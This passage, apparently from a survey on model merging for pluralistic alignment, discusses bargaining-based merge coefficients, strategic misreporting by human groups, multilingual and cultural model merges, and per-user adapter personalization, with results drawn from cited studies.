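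Navon and colleagues used Nash's formula during training. When one network learns several tasks, each task has a gradient, the direction in which small weight changes would improve that task fastest. These gradients often conflict. Their method, Nash-MTL, treats each task as a player and chooses a small update to the weights at each step. A task's gain is the inner product of the update and the task's gradient, which measures how far the update moves in that direction. The disagreement point is no update, which gives every task a gain of 0.

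The solution adds up the gradients g₁, g₂ and so on with coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on (unrelated to the α above), which satisfy

αᵢ × (gᵢ · (α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …)) = 1

for every task i. A task that the others hinder gets a larger coefficient. With two tasks, the solution is simply to rescale both gradients to the same length and add them. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a plain sum mostly follows the longer one, but the bargain gives them equal influence.

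On a benchmark of ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate networks and 49% for ordinary joint training. On a test of 11 molecular properties, it beat every other joint method, but its errors were on average 62% larger than those of separate networks. A much simpler method that only removed differences of scale beat most of the others there, so much of the benefit may come from ignoring scale. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adapts Nash-MTL to language models trained on several rewards, but limits how large or small the coefficients can get.

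In *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same equation to merging. Their models contain many small networks, called experts, and normally send each piece of text to only a few of them. The team merged the experts in each layer into a shared expert, using each expert's difference from the shared one in place of a gradient. Most of the improvements were small. On DeepSeek-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, accuracy rose from 44.77% to 44.92% on a broad knowledge test and from 16.53% to 16.77% on grade-school mathematics. A version that averaged the experts scored 44.85% and 16.63% on the same tests.

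The team also changed the disagreement point, the fallback if bargaining fails, from no update to the plain average of the expert models. Scores moved by only about 0.04 points, so they concluded that the benefit comes from the bargaining coefficients, not the fallback. When people bargain, the fallback can determine the whole deal, as it did with the three merges. The test measured only the merged model's overall accuracy, and the expert models have no interests that a bad deal could harm.

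The same objection applies to using this formula on value-specific models. The inner product measures how far the weights move in a group's direction, but people's satisfaction depends on the model's answers. With two groups, the formula would rescale their deltas to the same length. In the two-weight example, it gives coefficients of 0.69 and 0.31, close to the 0.65 and 0.35 from bargaining over the groups' scores. Suppose group 2 instead cares four times as much about x as about y, rather than the reverse. Its best model and its delta stay the same, so the formula still gives 0.69 and 0.31. Bargaining over the scores gives 0.84 and 0.16, because the reference model is now much worse for group 2.

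### When groups disagree about facts

Groups that share a model may have different beliefs as well as different values. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that differences in belief change which deals are efficient. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

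Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which works like a bet.

Critch proves that no robot with fixed priorities can carry it out. If Alice's priority is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always favors the same person. (At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie, but the robot still can't match the bet.) An efficient robot has to multiply each person's priority by the probability that person gave to what the robot observed. If the priorities start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, or 90% and 10% of the total, so Alice gets the whole cake. More generally, Critch shows that any Pareto-optimal policy must shift priority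 over time towards whoever's beliefs predict the machine's observations better.

A merge with fixed coefficients can't give more weight to a group whose predictions turn out to be right. Suppose one group expects religious replies to comfort most grieving users, and another expects them to upset most. The groups could agree in advance to survey users and then raise the coefficient of the group that predicted the results better. With stored adapters, making the new merge would take little compute, but the developer would still have to work out which coefficients match the new priorities.

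It is less clear that groups should want such a deal. Alice and Bob's combined satisfaction is 40 if they split the cake but 30 if one of them gets all of it, whatever color it appears to be. They prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Critch also assumes that both know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds. He adds that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal.

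### Would groups tell the truth?

No published study seems to have had real groups bargain over merge coefficients. The closest is *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which simulated choosing among rewarded soups of LLaMA-2 7B for two groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other humorous ones. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. The system chose the merge with the highest total satisfaction, weighted by each group's reported size, minus a KL penalty.

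The team tested two lies. A group could claim more members than it had, or exaggerate its differences from the other group by subtracting some of that group's preferences from its own. Both lies got the group a merge it liked better.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to charge each group for the satisfaction the others lose because it takes part. The three merges from earlier show how this works if satisfaction and money are on the same scale. If both groups tell the truth, the first merge has the highest total and is chosen. Without group 1, group 2 would have had 0.5 instead of 0.2, so group 1 pays 0.3. If group 2 triples its reported scores, the third merge is chosen instead. Group 2 then gains 0.3 but pays 0.4, because group 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the team's simulations, too, honesty was the best strategy once they added the payments.

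Charging groups for influence may suit hospitals or company departments that already share the cost of a model, but it would be strange to charge religious or political communities. The payment rule also depends on adding up the groups' satisfaction, so it doesn't extend to the product or max-min rule.

A group can't change the Nash solution by inflating all its scores by the same factor. But it can still lie about its fallback, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. In the three-merge example, group 1 can get the first merge by claiming a fallback a little over 0.36. If group 1 claims 0.7 and group 2 claims 0.3, no merge satisfies both claims, and the talks fail even though every merge would have helped both groups.

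Without payments, no method fully solves the problem of people misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can manipulate existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF. It also proves that any method that always makes honesty the best strategy can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction for k people. This follows from a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

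Weaker protection against misreporting is possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that ordinary preference training approaches a voting rule that rewards honesty when people can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead estimate how much each person values each feature of an answer and take the median for each feature, so someone already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating. Their guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, but a merge of a few models can't do that, because changing one coefficient usually changes many features at once.

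## Can models aligned to different cultures and languages be merged?

Groups with different values often speak different languages too. A merge of their models can carry over skill in a language without carrying over knowledge of the culture or its values. If the grieving user writes in Basque, for example, language skill determines whether the reply is grammatical, cultural knowledge determines whether it fits local funeral customs, and the culture's values determine whether it should mention faith.

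*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found that knowledge and norms don't always improve together. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a small model, with about 3 billion weights, on the same multilingual instructions. For one version, they added labels marking each example's cultural content, country and subject. The labeled version scored 8.0 points higher than the other on a test of what people in different countries consider acceptable behavior, but 1.0 point lower on a test of everyday facts about those countries. Each version was trained only once, so the small drop may be chance, but the large gain in norms clearly brought no gain in facts.

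### Adding a language by merging

The best evidence concerns language skill. *Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026) used merging to improve chat models in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. Only about 0.03% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, is in Basque, and small languages rarely have enough example instructions to train a chatbot. The team therefore took a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and trained it on about 3.5 billion tokens of text in one language. They then merged it with the chat version of the same base model, and also tried merging all four language models with the chat model at once.

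The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, and the last three columns give the percentage of instructions followed exactly.

| Language | Accuracy, original chat model | Accuracy, one-language merge | Accuracy, four-language merge | Instructions, original | Instructions, one-language | Instructions, four-language |
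|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 49.3 | 58.4 | 51.7 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 34.1 |
| Galician | 60.1 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| Catalan | 61.6 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 51.6 |

The one-language merges helped most in Basque, where the original model was weakest. The four-language merge was more accurate than the original in every language, but it kept only about a quarter of the one-language merge's improvement in Basque and almost none in Catalan. Each language's coefficient was a quarter of its value in the one-language merge. With the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, the four-language merge kept more of the improvement, between 38% and 76% depending on the language.

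Both kinds of merge in the table, which are plain averages, made Llama worse at following instructions, but the effect depended on the method and the model. When the team added the deltas to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the one-language merges followed instructions slightly better than the original model in all four languages. Adding the deltas to Llama improved instruction following only in Basque and worsened it in the other three languages.

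One of the merges also shows that multiple-choice tests can be misleading. Breadcrumbs, which discards the smallest and largest changes in each delta, gave the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 the best multiple-choice accuracy in Basque of the four methods tested (56.4%). But the merged model's translations into Basque scored only 0.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 9.4 for the plain average. The model could still pick the right answer from a list after it had lost the ability to write Basque. A merged model could likewise pass a multiple-choice survey of values even if it could no longer write in the language.

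Training on Basque text and instructions together worked better in Basque than merging. On the same Llama model, it reached 61.8% accuracy and followed 46.8% of instructions. But it lowered accuracy in Galician, Catalan and Spanish by 2 to 4 points, while the Basque merge changed those scores by about 1 point at most. A community that cares only about its own language would probably prefer joint training if it could afford to repeat it whenever a better chat model came out.

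Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also argue for merging mainly because of cost, in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*. For each of three tasks, they trained separate adapters for English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, then merged them. The best merges matched joint training on all five languages at summarization and commonsense reasoning. They were worse at judging the sentiment of a text, scoring 0.72 out of 1 overall against 0.75, mostly because the English score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Retraining only the English adapter and merging again raised the English score to 0.68 and cost $31.50, compared with $119.70 for retraining the joint model.

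In a test on the company's own data, the team set the coefficient for each language according to that language's importance to the business. This is sensible for a product, but if the adapters also carried their cultures' values, the same rule would give the values of the largest markets the most influence over everyone's answers.

Language skill may merge well because it relies on few of the weights that other skills need. Bandarkar and Peng, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, found that the weights most important for mathematics barely overlap with those most important for handling many languages. Merging can even improve performance across languages. *Model Merging* describes a merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models that answered science questions better than any of its parents. Accuracy in Dutch rose from 50% to 69%, and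 English, which started highest, gained 4 points. But a science question has the same right answer in Dutch and Italian, so what one model learned could only help the other. Two cultures' answers to a question about family duty may both be right and still conflict, and they probably depend on many of the same weights.

### Why a common starting point is not enough

A developer might hope to skip the shared reference model and merge models that different language communities have built from scratch. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses the Goldfish collection, which includes comparable single-language models for 350 languages, to study whether models trained on different languages develop similar internal structure.

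Even with similar structure, their weights would not be safe to average, because the units could be in a different order, as in the earlier example of the swapped network. Single-language models also tend to split text into different tokens, so the same row of weights may stand for a Basque word ending in one model and a Finnish word in the other. Valero and colleagues avoided both problems because all their language models and the chat model descended from one base model.

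Merges can still fail. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) merged models fine-tuned to translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, and translation quality collapsed. A single model trained on all four languages did about as well as the separate ones, so the merge didn't fail for lack of model capacity. The collapse was milder in a further test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, where the starting model was stronger, so its weakness in the first four languages may explain part of the failure. But even in the second test, the merge lost most of what fine-tuning had added.

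Early results were more encouraging. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compared merging with training on mixed data for safety in several languages. The best-balanced merge combined a safety model with a general one, interpolating along an arc between them instead of a straight line. It reduced harmful output by a further 3.1% and improved general performance by 7.0%. The study also reported good results from merging across languages.

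Later studies more often favored joint training. *Grow Up and Merge* (2025) found merges of language-specific models less effective than joint multilingual training, though larger models merged better than smaller ones. In *Family Matters* (2025), which adapted small models to Faroese, merging models of related languages helped mainly as a starting point for further training on Faroese. Kim and Lee's elaborate merge of four values also became useful only after more training.

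### When one language or culture takes over

A merged model can also stay accurate while losing the languages it was meant to preserve. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) merged five models that each reasoned in a different language. The merged model was very accurate, possibly more so than the alternatives, but it wrote all its reasoning in English. Checking only the final answers would have missed this problem. Training on a well-chosen mix of languages from the start avoided it.

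A dominant culture's values could displace others in the same way, because the reference model is rarely neutral. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' survey answers and those of six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes from a Chinese company, but with no instruction about culture, its answers were closest to those of the United States (a distance of 52) and furthest from China's (258). When the researchers prompted it to answer as a Chinese person would, its distance from China fell to 180, but it was still closer to the United States, at 143.

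Where two cultures' deltas cancel, the answers that depend on those weights are likely to return to the American-leaning default. Merging an Iranian model with a Japanese one could then produce a model that is closer to American culture than to either Iranian or Japanese culture. Model Stock makes this more likely because it pulls diverging models back towards the original. No study has shown this happening with cultures, but it would be easy to check by measuring the merged model's distance from the original model's culture as well as from the cultures of the two models that were merged.

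### Losing local answers

Some answers should differ between languages even when nobody disagrees about values. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of a user asking for the emergency number. A model that treats all languages alike might answer 911 in every language.

One study tested four methods for making a model handle different languages more similarly, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and six languages. One set of questions had the same answers everywhere. The other had answers that varied by country, with the country's name removed so that the model had to infer it from the language. All four methods raised average accuracy on the universal questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered it on the local ones. One method, which trains the model to prefer replies in the language of the question, raised average accuracy by 1.9 points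 on universal questions and lowered it by 3.4 points on local ones.

None of these methods merges whole models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about merging. A merged model also uses one set of weights for every language, but nobody seems to have measured whether merging loses local answers in the same way. Han and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers for universal knowledge and in deeper layers for local answers. To limit any such loss, a developer could therefore try averaging the middle layers across languages and keeping separate deeper layers for each.

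Merging also can't supply knowledge that none of the merged models has. Sahu and colleagues used a language model to tag 5.6 million training examples for cultural content. They found some in about 65% of examples from a large pretraining collection, compared with 12% of instruction examples, 18% of preference data and less than 1% of reasoning examples. Translating English instructions into another language adds practice in that language but hardly any local culture. Two adapters trained on translated data may therefore merge smoothly because they differ little in cultural content to begin with.

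Adding culture afterwards was also difficult. The same team further trained a finished multilingual model on the culturally tagged part of their instructions. Its score for norms rose by 0.2 points, but its scores for local facts and mathematics fell by 0.8 and 5.0. This was further training, not a merge, although some of the paper's tables join the names of the data and the model with a plus sign. The labels described earlier, which leave all the other data in place, gave better results.

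*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) does report that merging improved cultural knowledge. The researchers trained a model on questions about many cultures, then merged checkpoints from different points in that training. Every merging method they tried raised accuracy, and the choice of coefficients hardly mattered. Because all the checkpoints had learned from the same data, this is closer to the original model soups than to merging models trained on different cultures.

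### Merging five continents

*Cultural Palette* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of merging models with different values. It used 7,805 questions that people from 75 countries had asked chatbots. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each question, one each for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The team then trained one model per continent to prefer that continent's answer to the other four. This training makes the models differ more from each other, so they should be hard to merge.

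They combined the five models in three ways. Two were fixed merges, one with TIES and the other with Model Stock. The third sets new coefficients for every prompt. It compares the model's internal representation of the prompt with its representations of five short descriptions, one for each continent, and turns the results into five coefficients that sum to 1. It then blends part of each layer in those proportions. For example, a question about Kenya should give the African model a large share.

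The prompt-based merge had the highest scores on every continent. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, it scored between 77.88% and 79.49%, while fixed merges scored as low as 71.13% for Europe and 65.87% for Oceania. On Llama 3.1, it scored 71.05% for Africa and 70.76% for Oceania. Prompting and joint training did worse than the fixed merges, with Llama scores such as 59.58% for Africa and 60.79% for Asia. Yuan and colleagues report an advantage of 1.5 to 3.0 points over the strongest competing methods, so the 12-point gap for Oceania is presumably with the weaker fixed merges.

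A gain of 1.5 to 3 points is small for a system that has to keep the layers of five models available. The fixed merges' lead over joint training may be the more interesting result, since joint training did better in most of the language experiments. The team suggests that fixed merges score lower than this system because they dilute each region's values. That fits the four-language merge, but the scores can't show whether a merged model blended five views or mostly gave one continent's view.

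A more serious problem is that the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people from each continent. A second model judged whether each answer was consistent with the one GPT-4o had written for that continent. GPT-4o's answers also fell into clearly separate groups by continent, while the original conversations with people overlapped a great deal. Yuan and colleagues treat the overlap as a weakness of the original data, but it could equally mean that people on different continents have much in common, in which case the cleaner groups are partly stereotypes.

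A second test used real survey answers from 18 countries and scored how closely the distribution of a model's answers matched each country's. In this test, the prompt-based merge was part of a larger system in which the five continent models wrote drafts and the merged model then adapted them to the country. The table shows the published country scores for Llama 3.1, averaged by continent.

| Continent | Original model | Joint training | Full system without the merge | Full system |
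|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 66.7 | 69.2 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| Europe | 61.6 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| Asia | 63.7 | 67.5 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Africa | 65.0 | 65.9 | 69.3 | 75.4 |
| Oceania | 59.9 | 64.2 | 69.7 | 72.8 |

The merge added 3 to 6 points on every continent. Although the system was trained on continents, it also improved its match to individual countries. However, this test included no fixed merges, so it can't show whether setting the coefficients for each prompt was necessary. The comparison with joint training is also unreliable for the other model, Qwen2.5. Its joint-training scores are identical to Llama's prompting scores in all 18 countries, which looks like a copying error.

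### Does averaging cultures produce a bland middle?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuMA* that a single model trained on conflicting cultures suffers "mean collapse", in which it settles on a generic average that represents nobody. If half of a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 5.5.

The proof assumes that the model can produce only a single peak of this kind. A language model assigns a separate probability to every option, so it could put half the probability on 1 and half on 10. The proof therefore describes a risk inside the network more than a limit on the answers it can give.

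CuMA gives different cultures different weights by adding eight adapters to a fixed model. The system describes the user in a sentence, for example as a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, and converts the sentence into a list of numbers. At each adapted layer, a small router uses that list and the text to choose two of the eight adapters. The table shows how well different methods, applied to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey. The last column measures the distance between the predicted and actual spread of answers, so lower is better.

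| Method | Correct answers (%) | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.42 | 0.397 |
| Original model, prompted to answer as the person | 37.06 | 0.311 |
| One adapter for everyone | 34.30 | 0.254 |
| All weights retrained | 45.25 | 0.221 |
| Several adapters, chosen by the text alone | 46.50 | 0.235 |
| CuMA | 50.46 | 0.187 |

Retraining all the weights did worse than CuMA's adapters despite giving the model far more capacity, so the problem was not simply a lack of capacity. But separating people by profile explains only part of CuMA's gain. On Qwen3, removing the profile from the router cut accuracy from 50.64% to 47.08%, still above the 45.54% from retraining all the weights. Sun and colleagues softened their claim from "state-of-the-art" to "competitive" performance in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

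The direct evidence for mean collapse is weaker. Models with shared weights spread their probability more widely over the answers than CuMA did, with an entropy of about 1.38 against 1.17. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to even spreads over about 4 and 3.2 options. A model that had collapsed to the middle would put most of its probability on the middle answer and have low entropy. High entropy looks more like indecision or a mixture of the groups' answers. In open conversation, the models with shared weights used less varied word pairs than CuMA (a score of about 0.45 against 0.52), which fits the idea of a bland average better.

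All of this concerns joint training, and CuMA never merges separately trained models. In joint training, opposed examples pull on the same weights throughout. Separate training avoids that, but averaging the models still combines their opposed changes. The evidence on merging is mixed. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that merges of opposite styles scored close to models trained on mixed data, so merges might suffer any collapse that joint training causes. In *Cultural Palette*, the fixed merges did somewhat better than joint training. To settle this, someone could train CuMA's eight adapters on separate groups, merge them equally, and check whether the merged model gives middling answers to questions on which the groups differ widely.

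### Whose culture, and measured how?

A continent is a very crude group. In *Cultural Palette*, America includes both Bolivia and the United States, and Asia includes both Thailand and Russia. Countries are better, but Zhang and colleagues found a lot of disagreement within all five they studied. Grouping by language also mixes cultures. In the pretraining collection that Sahu and colleagues tagged, 32% of the cultural content in Spanish was about Spain, 13% about Mexico and 13% about Argentina. Han and colleagues had to pick one country for each language and chose Spain for Spanish, so a model that gave a Mexican answer to a question in Spanish would have lost points.

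Yuan and colleagues accept that cultures can be divided in many ways and say their method would work with any of them. The arithmetic does, but dividing cultures into more groups requires more models, each with less data, and shrinks each group's coefficient in a fixed merge.

CuMA partly avoids the need to define cultural groups in advance. Without any region labels, its router sent people from culturally similar countries to similar adapters. On profiles it had not seen in training, it lost only about 2 points of accuracy on average across nine cultural regions, while a single shared adapter lost nearly 8 in a similar comparison. However, the system needs to know a user's country, religion or age, which the user may not want to reveal. Such a profile is a better guide to a person's answers than their continent, but CuMA still predicted the wrong answer about half the time.

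Survey answers are also a limited measure of values. Someone may tell a researcher that religion is very important and still want only practical help from a chatbot after a death in the family. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing open-ended replies. GPT-4o rated replies from their best Qwen3 version above those from the original model 78.2% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' data and 76.8% on the conversations that *Cultural Palette* also used. Five human annotators who checked 100 of these judgments largely agreed with them. It would be more convincing if people from each culture judged the replies in their own language, and if the replies came from a merged model.

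A rising average can hide what each group gives up. Valero and colleagues' four-language merge of Llama was more accurate than the original model in all four languages, but speakers of each would have got higher accuracy still from a merge with their own language alone. The original model also followed instructions better than the four-language merge in all four languages, so speakers who cared more about that would have been better off with the original.

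Setting the coefficients for each prompt reduces the dilution, because the merge can weight Basque more heavily than the other three languages for a Basque question. But the system then has to infer the relevant culture from the prompt. If someone in Nairobi asks in English how to comfort a grieving friend, the question may contain no clue to their culture.

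## How can each user get a model merged for them?

A system that remembers its users can draw on their past data instead of inferring their culture or tastes from a single question. It can keep a complete adapter trained on each person's data, or a short list of coefficients per person for merging shared adapters. A private adapter can learn almost any habit in the user's data. Coefficients require far fewer resources, but they can only recombine what the shared adapters already contain.

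### What the two designs cost

Suppose a model has 32 layers, with rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each layer. If each matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096, its adapter consists of two thin matrices of 8 × 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 numbers in all. The adapters for all 64 matrices contain about 4.2 million numbers, which take up 8.4 MB at two bytes each. Storing a separate set of adapters for each of a million users would take 8.4 TB.

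With ten shared adapters, each user needs only ten coefficients. At four bytes per coefficient, storing the coefficients for a million users takes 40 MB, and the adapters take another 84 MB. The system can build a user's merged model when they arrive and discard it when they leave.

A large company can afford 8.4 TB of storage, so training time may be the bigger obstacle. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) report in *Personalized Pieces* that training a private adapter to predict one user's product ratings took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training adapters for a million users would take about 38 years of processor time, and the adapters would have to be retrained as users' tastes changed.

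### Training an adapter for each user

The best-known private-adapter method is One PEFT Per User, or OPPU, which Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes adapters.) It works as follows:

1. Train an adapter for the general task on other people's data, and fold it into the main model.
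2. Freeze that model and train a new adapter on one user's history, with each past record as an example.
3. Load that adapter whenever the user sends a request.

The team tested OPPU with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as predicting how a particular person would tag a movie or rate a product. Without personalization, the model predicted the right movie tag 47.8% of the time. A private adapter raised this to 60.0%, and putting four relevant records from the user's history in the prompt raised it to 62.2%. Using both raised it to 64.5%, so the adapter and the prompt supplied partly different information.

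The adapter's advantage over retrieval grew when the user's history was less relevant to the current question. In a task of predicting which paper a researcher would cite, the team kept only each person's 100 least relevant records. Accuracy with a retrieved record in the prompt fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

However, the test users were the 100 people with the longest histories. They averaged 56 to 960 records each, depending on the task, but a new user would have almost none.

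### Borrowing from other users

Several later methods build a new user's adapter from what the system has learned from other users' data. *Personalized Pieces* does this by merging. It trains adapters for 50 representative users and splits each one into pieces, one per adapted layer. It then runs the new user's history through the model, picks the pieces that best match the model's activations at each layer, and merges them with coefficients that sum to 1. The new user's adapter needs no training, and the system stores only the coefficients and a list of the chosen pieces for that user. On classification tasks, the method kept 99% of OPPU's performance with 1/38 of the storage.

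*MTA* (2025) merges whole adapters from the representative users most similar to the new user, weighting each adapter by similarity. It then trains a very small adapter on top, using the few examples the new user has supplied.

In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a network that takes a text profile of the user and generates a complete adapter in one step. Generating an adapter this way was 33 times faster than training one with OPPU. In the team's tests, the generated adapters had an average classification accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 56.8% for OPPU and 57.5% for a prompt containing the user's full history. Each request took 40 milliseconds with the generated adapter, compared with 462 milliseconds with the full-history prompt.

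In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that much of each user's private adapter repeats what other users' adapters contain. They identified common directions in one group's OPPU adapters, then measured how much of other users' adapters lay along them. 32 directions, or 0.8% of those available, captured 54% to 68% of the changes in those other adapters, measured by their squared size.

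LINEUP trains a shared bank of 32 small adapters. It uses the user's history to select candidates, then uses the current question to choose four of them and set their proportions in the merge. Finally, it corrects the model's internal signals using eight numbers specific to each user. The table compares the methods on Llama-2.

| Method | Numbers trained for each user | Movie tags correct (%) | Average error in product ratings |
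|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0 | 47.0 | 0.221 |
| Relevant history in the prompt | 0 | 55.2 | 0.216 |
| *Personalized Pieces* | 0 | 50.3 | 0.217 |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 0 | 52.1 | 0.215 |
| OPPU | 4.19 million | 61.9 | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 8 | 64.5 | 0.152 |

The shared bank did better than private adapters, although *Personalized Pieces* and the generated adapters did much worse here than in their own teams' tests. LINEUP adds 16 bytes of storage per user, not counting the history it also reads. With the shared bank included, it needs less storage than OPPU once there are 17 users.

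The eight personal numbers contributed little to the improvement. Without them, accuracy on movie tags was still 63.4%. When the team also stopped the system from using the current question to set the coefficients, accuracy fell to 58.5%. So one fixed merge per user loses a good deal of accuracy, because the same person needs different coefficients for different questions.

LaMP mostly tests how well a model predicts a user's habits, such as how they tag movies. A model that does this well may still fail to predict whether the user would want their faith mentioned after a death in the family. Learned adapters like LINEUP's also have no labels, such as "religious" or "concise", that a user could inspect.

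### Finding the coefficients from a user's choices

When each shared adapter does have a known purpose, the remaining problem is to find the right coefficients for each user. *The Missing Coefficients* infers them from choices between pairs of answers. Its authors trained 29 adapters for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories, each for a different reward. For a new user, the method then works like this:

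1. Show the user two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer.
2. Score both answers on every reward, put the rewards on a common scale, and calculate the differences.
3. Start by assuming that the user's priorities could be anything, with no reward favored in advance.
4. After each set of choices, give more credence to the priorities that would have made those choices likely.
5. Average the priorities, in proportion to their credence, and use the result as the merge coefficients.

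Suppose a user's priorities are 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for brevity, and one answer is one unit warmer but one unit less brief than another. The warmer answer's advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The method divides this by a temperature, which describes how erratic the user's choices are. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.8, so the user would choose the warmer answer 69% of the time. If the user consistently chooses warmer answers more often than that, the method raises its estimate of the warmth priority.

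Without any user choices, the method merges the models equally. Ten comparisons were enough to improve on the equal merge in all three tasks, but the main tests used 100 and 500. The table shows how often judges preferred the personalized merge to each alternative, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Alternative | Radiology, 100 / 500 comparisons | Captions, 100 / 500 | Stories, 100 / 500 |
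|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7 / 88.4 | 77.1 / 78.7 | 64.3 / 76.1 |
| Merge with coefficients guessed from a description of the user | 59.6 / 81.9 | 72.0 / 76.2 | 58.9 / 72.4 |
| Original model with inferred rules in the prompt | 63.9 / 73.2 | 50.2 / 60.3 | 52.0 / 61.0 |
| Equal merge with inferred rules in the prompt | 74.4 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 59.5 | 44.0 / 52.6 |
| Separate DPO training for each user | 37.9 / 57.6 | 7.9 / 16.0 | 36.1 / 49.0 |

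The "inferred rules" come from another language model, which reads the user's choices and writes down the principles that seem to explain them. For captions and stories, these rules did about as well as the merge after 100 comparisons. After 500, the merge did better, but for stories it only barely beat the rules used with an equal merge.

Separate training was usually better than merging, and for captions it was far better. One likely reason is that some users wanted things that no adapter covered, which no set of coefficients can supply. The method is also cautious because it starts by assuming equal priorities. In all three tasks, judges preferred answers from a version that dropped this assumption and chose the best-fitting coefficients, though its coefficients changed more from one small sample of choices to another.

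Nearly all the "users" were language models playing a role, and the same models supplied the choices and judged the results. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such simulations match real people. GPT-4o played 497 participants who had each ranked four chatbots. It picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations with the chatbots, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The results in the table therefore show that merging can satisfy a consistent judge, but they are much weaker evidence that it satisfies a particular person.

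### Sliders, questionnaires and hidden scales

Sliders need no examples. A user moves "concise" up and "friendly" down, and the system rescales the positions into coefficients. Personalized soups was even simpler, with users picking one trait from each pair. But users would have to know what they want and how far to move each slider. In *The Missing Coefficients*, having a language model choose coefficients from a written description of the user worked less well than inferring them from comparisons, even though that same description defined the simulated user.

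A slider may also not have the effect its label describes. In Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's merges, changing the sentiment coefficient had little effect near either end of its range. In Kim and Lee's merge, raising the coefficient for a value sometimes lowered the score on that value. A user would be less likely than a researcher to notice a slider that worked backwards. A developer could first measure the behavior at many settings, then space the slider's marks so that each step makes a similar difference. The developer shouldn't offer a slider that moves the behavior the wrong way.

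Another option is to try many merges and keep the one whose sample answers score best, as Rame and colleagues did. This works if a reward model can score the answers in the user's place. Otherwise, the user would have to read 200 answers to compare 20 merges with ten sample answers each.

Users can fill in a questionnaire about themselves instead of judging sample answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a standard psychological questionnaire with 57 items. Each item describes a person, and the user rates how similar they are to that person. The results give the user's relative priorities among 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. The same profile can be used for questions the user has never asked.

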